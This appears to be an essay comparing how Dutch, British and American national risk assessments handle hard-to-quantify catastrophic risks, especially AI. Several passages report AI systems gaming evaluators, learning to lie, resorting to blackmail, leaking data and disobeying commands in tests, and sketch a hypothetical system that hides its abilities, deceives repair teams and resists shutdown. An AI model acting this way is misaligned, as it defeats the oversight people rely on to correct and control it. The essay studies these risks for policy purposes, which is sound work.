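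One such scenario, titled "infiltration of public administration", imagines a "radical anti-establishment party" winning local elections and gaining a majority in a handful of councils. Van Houwelingen, a member of the right-wing party Forum for Democracy, challenged the justice minister about it in a set of parliamentary questions, *De Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2026* (2026). The analysts have good reason to consider threats to democracy, but when a scenario involves a party winning an election, they need to state exactly which later actions cause the harm. Otherwise readers may conclude that the government regards the election result itself as the danger.

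The Dutch analysis covers new technology mainly through scenarios about the systems it affects. Monterie (2026), in *Cyberaanval op cloudprovider grootste digitale veiligheidsrisico voor Nederland*, reports that a cyber attack on a major cloud provider is among the most likely scenarios with potentially large consequences. Hartholt (2026), in *Cyberaanvallen en afhankelijkheid Big Tech bedreigen nationale veiligheid*, adds that the analysts see dependence on foreign technology companies as a weakness that exposes the country to political pressure as well as to attacks. The cloud scenario is a good choice because so many organisations share cloud services. It makes the analysts consider several failures with one cause, which a list of separate attacks on hospitals, banks and ministries would not.

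A separate cyber assessment, NCTV's *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026), deals with AI more directly. It predicts that AI will change the field drastically over the next few years and strengthen the threat, while the defences of Dutch organisations improve more slowly. It also concludes that a cyber incident will disrupt Dutch society sooner or later. Because it gives no timeframe for this disruption, an official can't place the warning on the likelihood scale or tell how urgent it is.

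## Assessing a risk without assigning a probability

Every risk on a matrix needs a likelihood score. If assessors cannot defend a score, they can leave the risk out, guess, or describe it in some other way. Leaving it out may hide a serious danger, and if they guess, readers of the matrix cannot tell the guess from a measurement. The study for Congress by Willis and colleagues and the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* mostly describe such risks without a likelihood score.

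### RAND's reasons

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not centring their assessment on probabilities. The first is that there is little evidence to base them on. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and abrupt climate change depends on processes that scientists understand poorly. They don't expect structured surveys of experts to make up for the lack of evidence.

Willis and colleagues also think the six risks are too different to compare on one scale. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are natural processes that people barely affect. Pandemics, climate change and nuclear war depend on human activity that is decades or centuries old but still changing. The danger from AI comes from new activity that has not yet caused a catastrophe. They believe a single ranking would hide more than it revealed, because it would put a rate that geologists have estimated from rocks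 beside a guess about what governments and companies will decide.

The argument about evidence is strong for AI but weak for asteroids. The argument about comparison is less convincing, because people often compare probabilities from very different sources. Insurers, for example, price cover against both fire and fraud. If one estimate has much better support than another, the assessor can state a confidence level for each.

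Willis and colleagues give numbers for some risks. An asteroid about 30 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, hits the Earth roughly once a century, and one about 3,000 metres wide roughly once in 10 million years. They report a chance of less than 1% that warming will exceed 4°C. For AI, they say only that the likelihood of catastrophe is "deeply uncertain" and depends partly on human decisions.

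### Low confidence and low probability

"Deeply uncertain" is easy to misread as "unlikely". Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence in a judgement means the judgement could easily change, and does not indicate how probable the event is.

Suppose there are two bags of 100 balls. Someone has counted 50 red balls in the first, but nobody has looked inside the second. A person might give a 50% chance of drawing red from either bag, with high confidence for the first and low confidence for the second. If they then drew ten red balls in a row from the first bag, putting each one back, they should put it down to luck and keep their estimate at 50%. If they drew the same ten from the second bag, they should raise their estimate sharply. A minister who ignores AI because confidence in a forecast is low is assuming that the risk won't turn out to be higher than forecast.

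The terms for uncertainty can also cause confusion. Risk analysts usually call uncertainty "aleatory" if it comes from chance and would remain however much anyone knew, as with the next roll of a fair die, and "epistemic" if it comes from missing knowledge that more evidence could supply. Willis and colleagues instead use "aleatory" for things that people know or could find out, and "epistemic" for things that are both unknown and unknowable.

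Whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is an epistemic question in the usual sense, because better tracking would settle it. Willis and colleagues give the chance of a large impact as an example of aleatory uncertainty, for nearly the same reason, which is that astronomers can gather the evidence. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is the true probability of nuclear war. To most analysts, "epistemic" suggests that more research would help, but in the RAND study it means that nobody can know the answer unless research first makes the question answerable. An official who confused the two meanings could draw the wrong conclusion about research.

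### The same questions for every risk

In place of a common scale, Willis and colleagues ask a common set of questions. Each chapter covers:

- the pathways by which natural and human processes could lead to catastrophe;
- the consequences, in the four categories from deaths to reduced human capability;
- the quality of the evidence and the main uncertainties;
- the timing of the risk, and how it may change over the next decade;
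- the actions that people have taken or could take.

A reader can then compare the chapters as case studies. This takes longer than reading a matrix, but it shows *why* two risks differ.

Climate scientists call this kind of account a storyline. *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) defines a storyline as a physically consistent sequence of past events, or of plausible future ones. Scientists who use one try to understand what drives each step and whether that step is plausible, without assigning the sequence a probability in advance.

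One example is a flood in the Swiss Alps. On 8 October 2011 a cold front arrived, and heavy snow fell over the next two days. Warm, very wet air followed on 10 October, bringing rain and melting the snow. Floods and mudflows blocked roads and a tunnel. Weather forecasters missed the event because their models could not represent a local air current that greatly increased the rain on one side of a valley.

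A planner can use this sequence to think about a warmer climate without knowing the chance of a repeat. Warmer air carries more moisture, so the same winds would bring more water. Rain falling on snow would probably become rarer in autumn but more common in winter, when frozen ground may absorb less of the water. It is harder to predict whether the winds will behave the same way. The storyline separates what scientists understand well from what they don't, while a single probability would combine the two.

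An average can also describe a future that nobody expects. If storms shift north in one climate model and south in another, the average may show almost no change, which neither model predicts. Shepherd and colleagues prefer to present such futures separately.

They also argue that people respond more readily to events they can picture than to statistics. Their evidence from New York is mixed. Reports from 1995 onwards warned that a hurricane could flood the subway, and later studies simulated particular storms. The city still opened a new station at South Ferry in 2009, at a cost of about $550 million, without substantial flood defences. Hurricane Sandy flooded it three years later, and it did not reopen until 2017. But the studies did influence emergency plans, which were cheaper than flood defences. Staff removed signal equipment from the tunnels most likely to flood, and most of the subway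 was running again within a week instead of perhaps a month.

Shepherd and colleagues acknowledge that storylines can seem anecdotal and unscientific, but argue that physics limits what a weather storyline can contain. This defence is good for floods but much weaker for AI, because there is no equally well-tested theory of what an advanced system could not do. Detail can also make an unlikely story more convincing.

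### From a pathway to a response

Willis and colleagues describe pathways in detail because somebody might intervene at each step. They take this idea from M. Granger Morgan, a specialist in technological risk. Morgan divides a risk into exposure processes, which put people or property in harm's way, and effects processes, which do the damage. Human perception and valuation then determine how the damage affects what people care about.

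This leads to four kinds of action, which Willis and colleagues illustrate with a severe solar storm that could damage electricity grids:

- Reduce the likelihood of the harm, for instance by relying less on electricity.
- Disrupt the mechanism, by shielding equipment or shutting it down automatically when a warning arrives.
- Reduce the severity, with small local grids and spare high-voltage transformers, which take a long time to make.
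- Improve response and recovery, with stocks of food and well-funded repair teams.

An official can draw up this list without knowing how likely the storm is. Deciding how many transformers to buy is another matter.

The study's other framework, from the International Risk Governance Council, distinguishes three reasons a risk may be hard to assess. Complexity means causes are difficult to trace or quantify, uncertainty means data is missing or poor, and ambiguity means people see the risk differently. Better data can reduce uncertainty, but it won't settle a disagreement between people who want different things from AI.

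For AI, Willis and colleagues list ways to prevent a catastrophe but mark response and recovery "not applicable", because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. This seems a mistake, since the strategy that Congress requires for food, water and shelter would help with many AI disasters, whatever their exact cause. Leaving out response and recovery also seems inconsistent with the study's later advice to favour measures that work against several risks, partly because they offer some protection against surprises.

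### The chart of evidence and extent

The final chapter places examples of the six risks on a chart. The horizontal axis runs from regional consequences on the left to global ones on the right. The vertical axis is the quality of the evidence, with the *weakest* evidence at the top. Willis and colleagues then recommend a different approach for each part:

| Part of the chart | Examples | Recommended approach |
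|---|---|---|
| Good evidence, regional harm (bottom left) | Small asteroids, local effects of an eruption, natural hazards made worse by climate change | Use existing emergency plans, test them and fill any gaps |
| Good evidence, global harm (bottom right) | Natural pandemics, larger asteroids, global effects of an eruption | Make plans together with other countries |
| Weak evidence (top) | AI, intentional pandemics, extreme climate change | Test plans against many scenarios, run exercises and adapt as information arrives |

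AI appears twice in the chart, once for its effects on existing risks and once for unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a broadly capable system whose goals conflict with human interests. Unaligned artificial general intelligence is also among the global risks, for which Willis and colleagues recommend international monitoring and cooperation. For the chart as a whole, they want more research and a mix of general measures, such as stronger public services, and specialised ones, such as deflecting asteroids.

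The chart is more useful than a matrix for deciding how to prepare, because an official who used it would not write a detailed emergency plan for an event that nobody can describe. But it can't show which risk to deal with first, because it has no axis for likelihood and geographic extent is only one part of severity. The positions on the chart are also the authors' own qualitative judgements.

### The British method for chronic risks

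The British government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers problems that are already under way, such as biodiversity loss, so the useful questions are how far each will go and what else it will affect.

The UK Government asked academics and other departments to challenge its evidence reviews. It held futures workshops only on subjects existing government scenarios did not cover, then mapped how the risks affect one another. The entry for each risk sets out current evidence, vulnerabilities and possible remedies, followed by short-term trends and longer-term uncertainties.

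Some of the mapping's findings don't depend on probabilities. Challenges to international institutions directly affect more risks than any other item on the list does, because countries that can't cooperate struggle to deal with problems such as pollution and terrorism. The dominance of global technology companies affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it. Officials concluded that progress on other risks would do little to reduce that dominance, so the government would need measures aimed directly at it.

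However, a count gives a link that greatly increases the chance of war the same weight as one that slightly increases fraud. The wording of the entries is similarly vague about likelihood. For example, one entry's statement that AI-enabled disinformation "could increase mistrust in government" would be true whether the chance was 5% or 95%.

In the government's exercise for combining chronic risks, participants write several short scenarios and keep the most challenging one. They trace its consequences over two to three years, then three to five, then five to twenty. They sort their possible responses into things to change now, ways to cope, opportunities to use, activities to continue and activities to end, and then choose three priorities. The guidance advises against rejecting early ideas as too improbable, which is sensible for finding neglected dangers. But the exercise has no later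 step for estimating how likely the chosen scenario is, so a group could spend its money on an unlikely one.

### Testing a policy against many futures

Robust decision-making, a method developed at RAND, deals more directly with choosing a policy. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends it when the future is too uncertain for conventional analysis. The catastrophic risk assessment, which Lempert co-wrote, advises governments to look for strategies that work reasonably well in many futures instead of the best strategy for one.

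Robust decision-making starts with a proposed policy, whereas analysts usually agree on probabilities first and then look for the best policy. Analysts use a computer to test the proposal in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for conditions shared by the futures in which it fails, change the policy to deal with those conditions, and test it again. The result is often a policy with signposts, which are events that officials watch for so they know when to change course.

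A very small version shows the reasoning. Suppose a government can let companies release powerful AI models immediately, or require six months of limited use first. The table gives invented net benefits in billions of pounds:

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress, safeguards work | Fast progress, safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 10 | 40 | −100 |
| Staged release | 8 | 30 | −10 |

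Immediate release is better in two of the three futures. To compare the policies without probabilities, an analyst can calculate "regret", which is how far each policy falls short of the better one in each future. The regrets, in billions of pounds, are 0, 0 and 90 for immediate release, and 2, 10 and 0 for staged release. Staged release is more robust because it is never more than £10 billion worse than immediate release.

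The analyst can also work out which probabilities would change the decision. Staged release has the higher average benefit if the chance of the third future is above 10%, no matter how the remaining probability is divided between the other two. Two ministers who put that chance at 15% and 60% should therefore both choose staged release, even though they disagree strongly about AI. Immediate release has the higher average benefit if the chance of the third future is below about 2%. Between those two thresholds, the better choice depends on how likely fast progress is.

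The result still depends heavily on which futures the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst adds a fourth, in which a pandemic begins and models already in wide use help to produce a vaccine quickly. In this future, immediate release gains £50 billion and staged release loses £60 billion. The largest regret for staged release is now £110 billion, against £90 billion for immediate release, so the ranking reverses. An analyst who leaves this future out because it seems far-fetched is making a judgement about its probability.

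*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) restates the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. The method achieves this when ministers disagree about numbers that turn out not to affect the decision. If the numbers do affect it, the method shows ministers exactly what they need to agree on.

### Could AI cause human extinction?

RAND used scenario analysis to study whether AI could cause human extinction in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, its lead author, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Forecasts of the probability of extinction by 2100 often range from 0 to 10%, and the team doubted that they were much use to policymakers. It instead tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

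Vermeer's team asked whether AI could cause human extinction, and left aside whether it would try. They considered three dangers that people already associate with extinction: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about and would not happen by accident, but they could not rule it out.

They also found that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: that goal, control over important physical systems, the ability to win human help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep operating without people. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. This list is probably the study's most useful result, because researchers can test for some of these abilities without agreeing on the probability of extinction.

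*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the campaigning organisation Existential Risk Observatory, calls the conclusion overconfident. It objects that an advanced system need not limit itself to the three dangers the team chose. It also argues that AI could take control of a society without killing most of its members, and could then cause extinction over any length of time. It compares such a takeover to the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender.

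The objection about the choice of dangers is sound. One convincing scenario shows that something is possible, but analysts who find none can't conclude that it is impossible, because they may have missed one. The argument about control is more speculative, since it assumes that a system could gain and keep control of the whole world. This pathway still deserves its own analysis, and a permanent loss of control could be a global catastrophe even if humanity survived.

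Vermeer also advises against halting AI development, arguing that people should not give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Whether that advice is sound depends on at least a rough probability. It would be easy to accept if the chance of extinction were one in a billion, but very hard at one in three.

### What assessors lose without a number

Congress asked for an estimate of the cumulative risk, but Willis and colleagues don't list this among their tasks. They say that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. They can defend this because one can know that a risk is rising without knowing how high it is. For example, a council that sends more lorries past a school makes an accident more likely, even if nobody has calculated the chance.

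The assessment is unclear even about whether the risk from AI is rising. Its table of trends lists the risk as increasing, but according to the text, uncertainties make it difficult to determine the change with any confidence. The assessment could have given Congress the range of published estimates for AI, as it did for nuclear war. That would have shown that experts disagree and that many of them do not consider the risk negligible.

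Setting priorities, like releasing an AI model, involves unwritten judgements about probability, and readers will make their own. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, praised the RAND study, summarised its six risks in a table, and concluded that concern about climate change should not overshadow the others. Robust decision-making partly answers this objection, because some measures are worth having across a wide range of probabilities. But it can't be used to choose between two expensive measures that each help in only one future.

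The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can later check an assessment that gives no probability. If events that an expert gave a 2% chance keep happening, the expert was wrong, but no outcome can contradict a judgment of "deeply uncertain". Defenders of assessment without probabilities can reply that a probability of catastrophe is almost as hard to check, since good and bad forecasters look much the same after a few years without a catastrophe. A storyline may be easier to test, because its early steps should appear long before the catastrophe.

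That reply works only if assessors state in advance which steps they expect, and by when. For AI, they could assign no probability to the catastrophe itself but estimate the probability that earlier steps will happen by given dates, such as a model passing a specified test of its ability to operate without human help. They could also state how high the chance of catastrophe would have to be to change their advice. Pielke recommends updating the American assessment every year or two instead of every ten years, which would be often enough to score those forecasts while they could still affect a decision.

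## How British and American assessments have treated AI

Nobody designed these assessment methods for AI. Willis and colleagues gave it its own chapter, alongside those on asteroids and nuclear war. British officials classed it as a chronic risk and told departments to show how it affects the emergencies already on their lists. In both countries, assessors treat AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. This approach suits cyber attacks and engineered diseases fairly well, but it is much less suited to an AI system that people can no longer control. The main British dispute is about that last case.

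### The American chapter

The Department of Homeland Security published the American study around the end of October 2024, according to Pielke. Its examples of AI models include GPT-4 and PaLM, which were more than a year old by then.

Willis and colleagues start by distinguishing AI from the other five risks because it has no physical effect of its own, whereas an asteroid hits the ground and a pandemic makes people ill. They compare AI to "pouring gas on a fire", because it intensifies dangers that human decisions already create. Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe can use AI to help, or an AI system that controls something important can act against human goals.

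They describe five weaknesses that could lead to either outcome:

- AI can give dangerous information to people who could not otherwise get it.
- Designers may specify the wrong goal. In a 2017 experiment, researchers rewarded a robot hand when a human observer thought it had grasped a ball. The robot learned to hover its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked the same to the observer.
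- AI may fail in conditions unlike its training. Face-analysis programs trained mostly on lighter-skinned people misclassified up to 35.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.
- Attackers can manipulate AI. Researchers made a self-driving car's vision system miss a stop sign by putting stickers on it.
- Errors can be hard to notice and correct. A lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had supplied were real, accepted its assurance, and submitted invented cases to a court.

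Training a system to be honest runs into several of these problems at once. A trainer can punish only detected lies, so the system may learn to lie more skilfully.

These failures all happened, but they fell far short of a global catastrophe. The study relies mostly on scenarios to describe how failures like these could lead to one.

### Nuclear, biological and environmental risks

The nuclear scenarios are the most detailed. Willis and colleagues think the least likely is one in which a badly designed system sets off a weapon that nobody meant to use. They think it is much more likely that a decision-support system would wrongly report an incoming strike and a human leader would order retaliation. A government might also start a war because it believed, rightly or wrongly, that AI and better sensors could find all of its enemy's weapons. AI could add to the risk without being part of any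 weapons system, for instance by making military deception so effective that rival powers stop trusting each other.

The biological evidence is weaker. In 2022, researchers reported that they had changed the goal of a drug-discovery AI model to reward toxicity and used it to design chemical weapons. They thought anyone who could build such models could easily do the same. But nerve agents do not spread from person to person, so the experiment is only weak evidence about pandemics. In a second, more relevant study, a language model suggested a cover story for obtaining a pandemic agent. Willis and colleagues stress that an attacker would still need the equipment and skill to turn a design into a weapon.

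On the environment, the study gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that maximises farm output and clears forests because nobody told it that forests have value. It also cites an estimate that training one model released about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, roughly the yearly emissions of 55 people. That is too little to matter to the climate, though newer models can need far more energy. The study judges AI about as likely to be used in ways that cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are to cause one anyway, "which seems high as it is". Elsewhere, it puts the chance of warming above 4°C at less than 1%, so it is unclear what "high" means.

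None of these scenarios includes an estimate of how much AI raises the risk. One reason the assessment gives is that the underlying risks are uncertain, since nobody has a credible probability for nuclear war. But experts can sometimes estimate an increase without agreeing on the starting point. Suppose one expert puts the chance of nuclear war at 0.1% a year and another at 1%. They might still agree that a particular warning system would raise that chance by a fifth, which would give both a reason to fix the system. With even a rough multiplier, Congress could have judged whether AI adds slightly to the older risks or could come to dominate them.

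### Failing institutions and human disempowerment

Willis and colleagues also consider slower damage to economies, governments and infrastructure. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in one day because of a fault in new software, and AI could make such errors faster and larger. Attackers could overload the grid by sending fake discount offers that persuade people to use electricity at peak times. In Argentina's 2023 presidential election, one campaign made a fake video of its opponent explaining how a market in human organs would work.

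They think that whether such disruption becomes a global catastrophe depends more on how fragile and connected the affected systems are than on any revolutionary ability of AI. If they are right, a government can reduce much of this risk by strengthening its institutions, without predicting what the next AI model will do.

They are most sceptical about disempowerment, in which very capable AI systems take control away from humanity. They call its likelihood over a century unknowable, and find "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years. They also ask what such a system would have to do to cause a catastrophe.

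The 30-year judgement has less support than it appears to. The two works cited for it are about whether AI is conscious and whether new abilities really appear suddenly in language models. A system could escape human control without being conscious, and even if progress had been gradual. The judgement also rests on a stricter test than the one applied elsewhere, since compelling evidence isn't required for the claim that a false alarm from an AI system could start a nuclear war.

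### Thin evidence and missing responses

Willis and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is deeply uncertain and that any estimate has little data or rigorous modelling behind it. Their literature search found 16,799 results on threats from AI, but only 21 of these also matched their terms for catastrophic risk assessment. Even fewer did for asteroids (9) and supervolcanoes (2), but astronomy and geology provide direct evidence about those hazards.

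The AI chapter contains some probabilities, although the summary tables leave them out. In surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity, such as extinction. In a similar 2019 survey, the figure was 2%. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, estimated a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050. Only that estimate has a date within the 30 years Congress asked about. It is about 25 times the chance of a supereruption over 30 years, though it measures opinion and the supereruption figure comes from geology.

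To make a catastrophe less likely, the study lists the development of safe and trustworthy systems, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. To stop one that has begun to unfold, it lists:

- assessing AI separately for each use;
- keeping people in charge of decisions in high-risk areas;
- monitoring systems after release;
- keeping the ability to modify or withdraw them.

The paper warns that companies may lack the incentive to do all this, because they can profit from an opaque model while its mistakes harm other people.

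The study lists nothing that would reduce the severity of an AI catastrophe. It also marks response and recovery "not applicable" because the pathways are so uncertain. This conflicts with its account of AI as an amplifier of other risks. If AI contributes to a nuclear war or a pandemic, people will need the food stocks and medical countermeasures that the study recommends for those disasters. Uncertainty is a better reason in the case of disempowerment, but even there "unknown" would have been more accurate.

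### What has changed since 2024

Some of these findings are now out of date. Willis and colleagues left open whether AI would keep improving quickly, and cited researchers who expected progress to slow. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, as its results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad showed.

The five weaknesses also leave out AI that both supplies information and carries out parts of an attack. By late 2025, Murray and colleagues were modelling its effect on each stage of a cyber attack.

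The largest change concerns loss of control. In 2024, Willis and colleagues described scenarios of catastrophe from highly capable AI as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". There is now some experimental evidence, which the House of Lords Library summarised for a debate in January 2026. In one study, researchers gave AI models harmless business goals in a fictional company and put them under pressure. Some models resorted to blackmail, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, reported that models had improved at some of the abilities they would need to evade human control.

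A staged test can provoke behaviour that would be rare in ordinary use. The House of Lords Library also reported that experts agreed existing systems could not undermine human control, though that judgement covers only the systems of 2025. Even so, the disempowerment scenario is no longer purely a thought exercise, because researchers can now test parts of it.

Researchers have also started work on the part of the table marked "not applicable". The British government commissioned RAND to study how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents. RAND Europe's recommendations, published in July 2025, include agreed criteria for detecting an incident, procedures for raising the alarm, and containment measures that people can use quickly.

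The account of American policy is also out of date. It describes a 2023 executive order that made developers share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The judgment that the risk from AI is deeply uncertain has held up better. Newer surveys have changed the estimates, but experts still disagree, and no global AI catastrophe has occurred that would resolve the disagreement.

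### AI in the British documents

In the foreword to its 2023 register, the UK Government wrote that technologies such as AI bring opportunities and "a number of risks". It treated AI as a chronic risk, and did so again in the January 2025 edition, where it said that AI has implications for both chronic and acute risks. It gave two examples, neither of them an acute emergency: more misinformation, and a loss of economic competitiveness if people handle the technology badly. The register listed AI among 26 chronic risks, but the analysis behind the list was still classified.

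The public *Chronic Risks Analysis* followed in July 2025, with a four-page entry on AI. The UK Government concentrates there on the most capable general-purpose models. It says the computing power used to train AI models is doubling every three to four months, which would multiply it by 8 to 16 each year. Officials took the doubling time from a 2023 review, so the estimate was already two years old.

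The entry covers a wide range of harms. AI can make biased decisions, and attackers can corrupt its training data. Criminals use it to commit fraud and produce images of child sexual abuse. If it replaces workers, the government may collect less income tax. Officials expect that in the short term AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust, especially among people who have lost their jobs, and that freely available models could help less skilled attackers. In the longer term, they are unsure how many jobs AI will replace or create, and they think an arms race could make it harder to reach international agreement on misuse.

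A diagram links AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic:

- organised crime;
- fraud;
- disinformation;
- harm to vulnerable people;
- the dominance of global technology companies.

The other two, cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, are acute. The entry on plant pests also notes that farmers use AI to spot disease, and that someone could use it to engineer a plant pathogen.

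The entry does not discuss loss of control. It warns that progress may outpace safety measures, but every specific danger it describes comes from people misusing AI, from flawed outputs, or from economic and social change. The UK Government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029.

Defence Online (2026) counts seven new risks in the 2026 register, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water systems and police systems. In its guide to the register, the UK Government presents AI mainly as changing existing entries, such as those for cyber attacks. It still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, and mentions no new entry for an AI failure or a loss of control over AI.

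On the same day, the Cabinet Office published *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), which reports on the government's wider resilience programme. It lists AI among the "longer term challenges", as a source of large risks to the economy, jobs and social trust. Although AI had changed a great deal since 2023, the same description would have fitted then.

### The AI risk register that outsiders cannot read

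In February 2026, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, the minister who replied, did not say yes or no. He said that AI was already a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has its own AI risk register (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That register covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

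Little else about the DSIT register is public. Jarvis did not say how many scenarios it contains, how likely officials think they are, or who would lead the response. The House of Lords Library describes a Central AI Risk Function, which DSIT set up in autumn 2023 to coordinate work on AI risks with the AI Security Institute. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a log of AI risks and share it with that team. The toolkit does not say whether the logs feed into the register.

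Another parliamentary question in February was about what assessment the government had made of the risks from advanced AI. In its reply, available on Parallel Parliament, the government described the AI Security Institute's work and promised to "remain vigilant", but gave no findings.

Responsibility for AI risks is also divided among departments. In January 2026, DSIT said in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament that it does not set danger thresholds for risks that other departments are responsible for. Four departments, including the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, manage risks from CBRN weapons. So although DSIT knows the most about AI, it would not decide when an AI system gives too much help to someone building such a weapon.

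The DSIT register is still useful, because officials can use it to discuss weaknesses that they would not want to publish. But a bank, hospital or local resilience forum cannot prepare for a scenario it has not seen. The government describes its approach to the national register, by contrast, as "transparent by default".

### Should loss of control be an acute risk?

Mohamed's question was unusually specific, as most people who raise loss of control in Parliament want research or legislation. In October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, warned of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm, though he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". In an exchange published by Westminster Brief, a peer quoted the AI Security Institute's warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss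 of control" in the worst case.

Campaigners have helped keep the subject in front of Parliament. ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligent AI, has the support of more than 100 parliamentarians. According to Westminster Brief, the peer who opened a Lords debate on the subject thanked the group for helping with the speech. The number of politicians who raise an issue is a poor measure of the evidence for it, though the group's involvement doesn't make the concern wrong.

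The government's main argument is about the purpose of the register. In October 2025, Jarvis had told an MP who asked about climate tipping points that the register covers discrete events that need an emergency response and are "likely to occur over the next two-five years" (Parallel Parliament, *Climate Change*, 2025). Officials could reasonably doubt that loss of control meets either condition. A vague entry might also alarm people without giving them guidance on what to do.

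The likelihood condition is easy to meet because the register already includes very unlikely events. In the 2025 edition, the UK Government estimated that the chance of a dangerous pathogen being accidentally released from a laboratory was less than 0.2% over five years. Loss of control over AI could be rated just as unlikely and still qualify.

Whether loss of control over AI is a discrete event depends on which kind is meant. The House of Lords Library distinguishes passive from active loss of control. Passive loss happens when people stop supervising AI properly, perhaps because its decisions are too fast to follow or because competitors have cut their checks. This happens gradually, so it fits the chronic category. In active loss, an AI system undermines human control itself, for example by hiding what it can do. If such a system disrupted a public service and resisted attempts to shut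 it down, the government would need an emergency response within hours.

Listing an AI risk as acute would require a lead department to write and score the usual reasonable worst-case scenario. According to the Cabinet Office, that department would also have to put its assessment before an expert panel with an independent chair and ensure there are plans for response and recovery. The duty to plan is probably the best reason to create an entry, because somebody would have to decide who can order a data centre to disconnect a system and what happens to the services that depend on it.

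Scoring would be harder. Officials would first have to choose between their methods for hazards and threats. A runaway AI system has no human attacker, which suggests a hazard, but it might respond to defences as an attacker does. The method for threats may therefore work better, with the system's tendency to evade control replacing intent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a widely used system seriously tries to evade control within two years, a 20% chance that it has the necessary abilities, and a 25% chance that the safeguards then fail. The combined chance is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.5%, which scores 2 out of 5. If each of these invented figures could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the combined chance could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 13.5%, and the score from 1 to 4.

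That range is too wide to rank loss of control against floods, but the government can still plan for it. It should add an acute entry for active loss of control, with a low confidence rating and a limited scenario, such as a system that disrupts payments for a week. It should leave the gradual version in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* and describe it there explicitly. Human extinction scenarios would add little to a document for local planners, and the government needs to assess them separately.

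### The comparison with engineering biology

Engineering biology, also called synthetic biology, applies engineering methods to living things, for example by designing new cells or proteins. It resembles AI in several ways that matter to assessors, so comparing the two helps show which problems are specific to AI.

| | Engineering biology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| British assessments | A chronic risk, with separate acute entries for laboratory releases, CBRN attacks and pandemics | A chronic risk that affects acute entries such as cyber and CBRN attacks |
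| American assessment | Part of the pandemic chapter | A chapter of its own |
| Main route to harm | Disease in people, animals or crops, or damage to ecosystems | Other technologies, institutions and human decisions |
| Evidence on catastrophic misuse | Little | Little |
| Response and recovery in the American study | Faster medical countermeasures, better communication, evacuation | "Not applicable" |

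AI and biotechnology can both serve honest and malicious users, and both are becoming easier to use. The UK Government reports that sequencing a human genome cost $300 million in 2003 and $525 in 2022. It warns that open resources, cheaper tools and language models have made biology easier to misuse, and that rules in some countries may not keep up. Evidence about the risks of both technologies is also limited. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence for assessing the risk of a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered pathogen.

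Releases of engineered organisms, like releases of AI, can be difficult to undo. An engineered organism can reproduce and spread through an ecosystem, much as a harmful program can copy itself between computers. Both technologies also depend on supplies that governments can try to control. British officials have published guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and Willis and colleagues mention limits on who can obtain the specialised hardware for training large AI models.

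Engineering biology is easier to assess than AI, mainly because assessors know what kind of harm to expect. Even when a pathogen is new, doctors know they will need tests, treatments and ways to slow its spread. The British pandemic entry can therefore cover a disease whether it comes from an animal, a laboratory or a terrorist. AI could contribute to harms as different as a power cut, a war or a corrupted benefits system, and each requires different experts and a different lead department.

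For many of these harms, planners don't need to know that AI was the cause, because they prepare for consequences that different emergencies have in common. But they do need to know if an AI system is still active and working against the repairs. Unlike a virus, which can evolve resistance to a drug, an AI system could read the emergency plan, send false messages to the repair teams or pretend that they have switched it off. Researchers already test AI models for some of these abilities, such as deception, but neither country's public assessment yet includes a scenario in which a system uses them during an emergency.

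## Risk assessments designed for AI alone

Specialists in AI risk tend to start with a particular model and ask what it can do, how it tends to behave and who could get hold of it, whereas national assessors usually start with an emergency, such as a power cut, and ask whether AI makes it worse. The specialists have no AI catastrophes to count, so they rely on tests, experiments with users and reports of smaller failures. They also try to decide in advance which results would be too dangerous to accept.

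### Evidence in place of a disaster record

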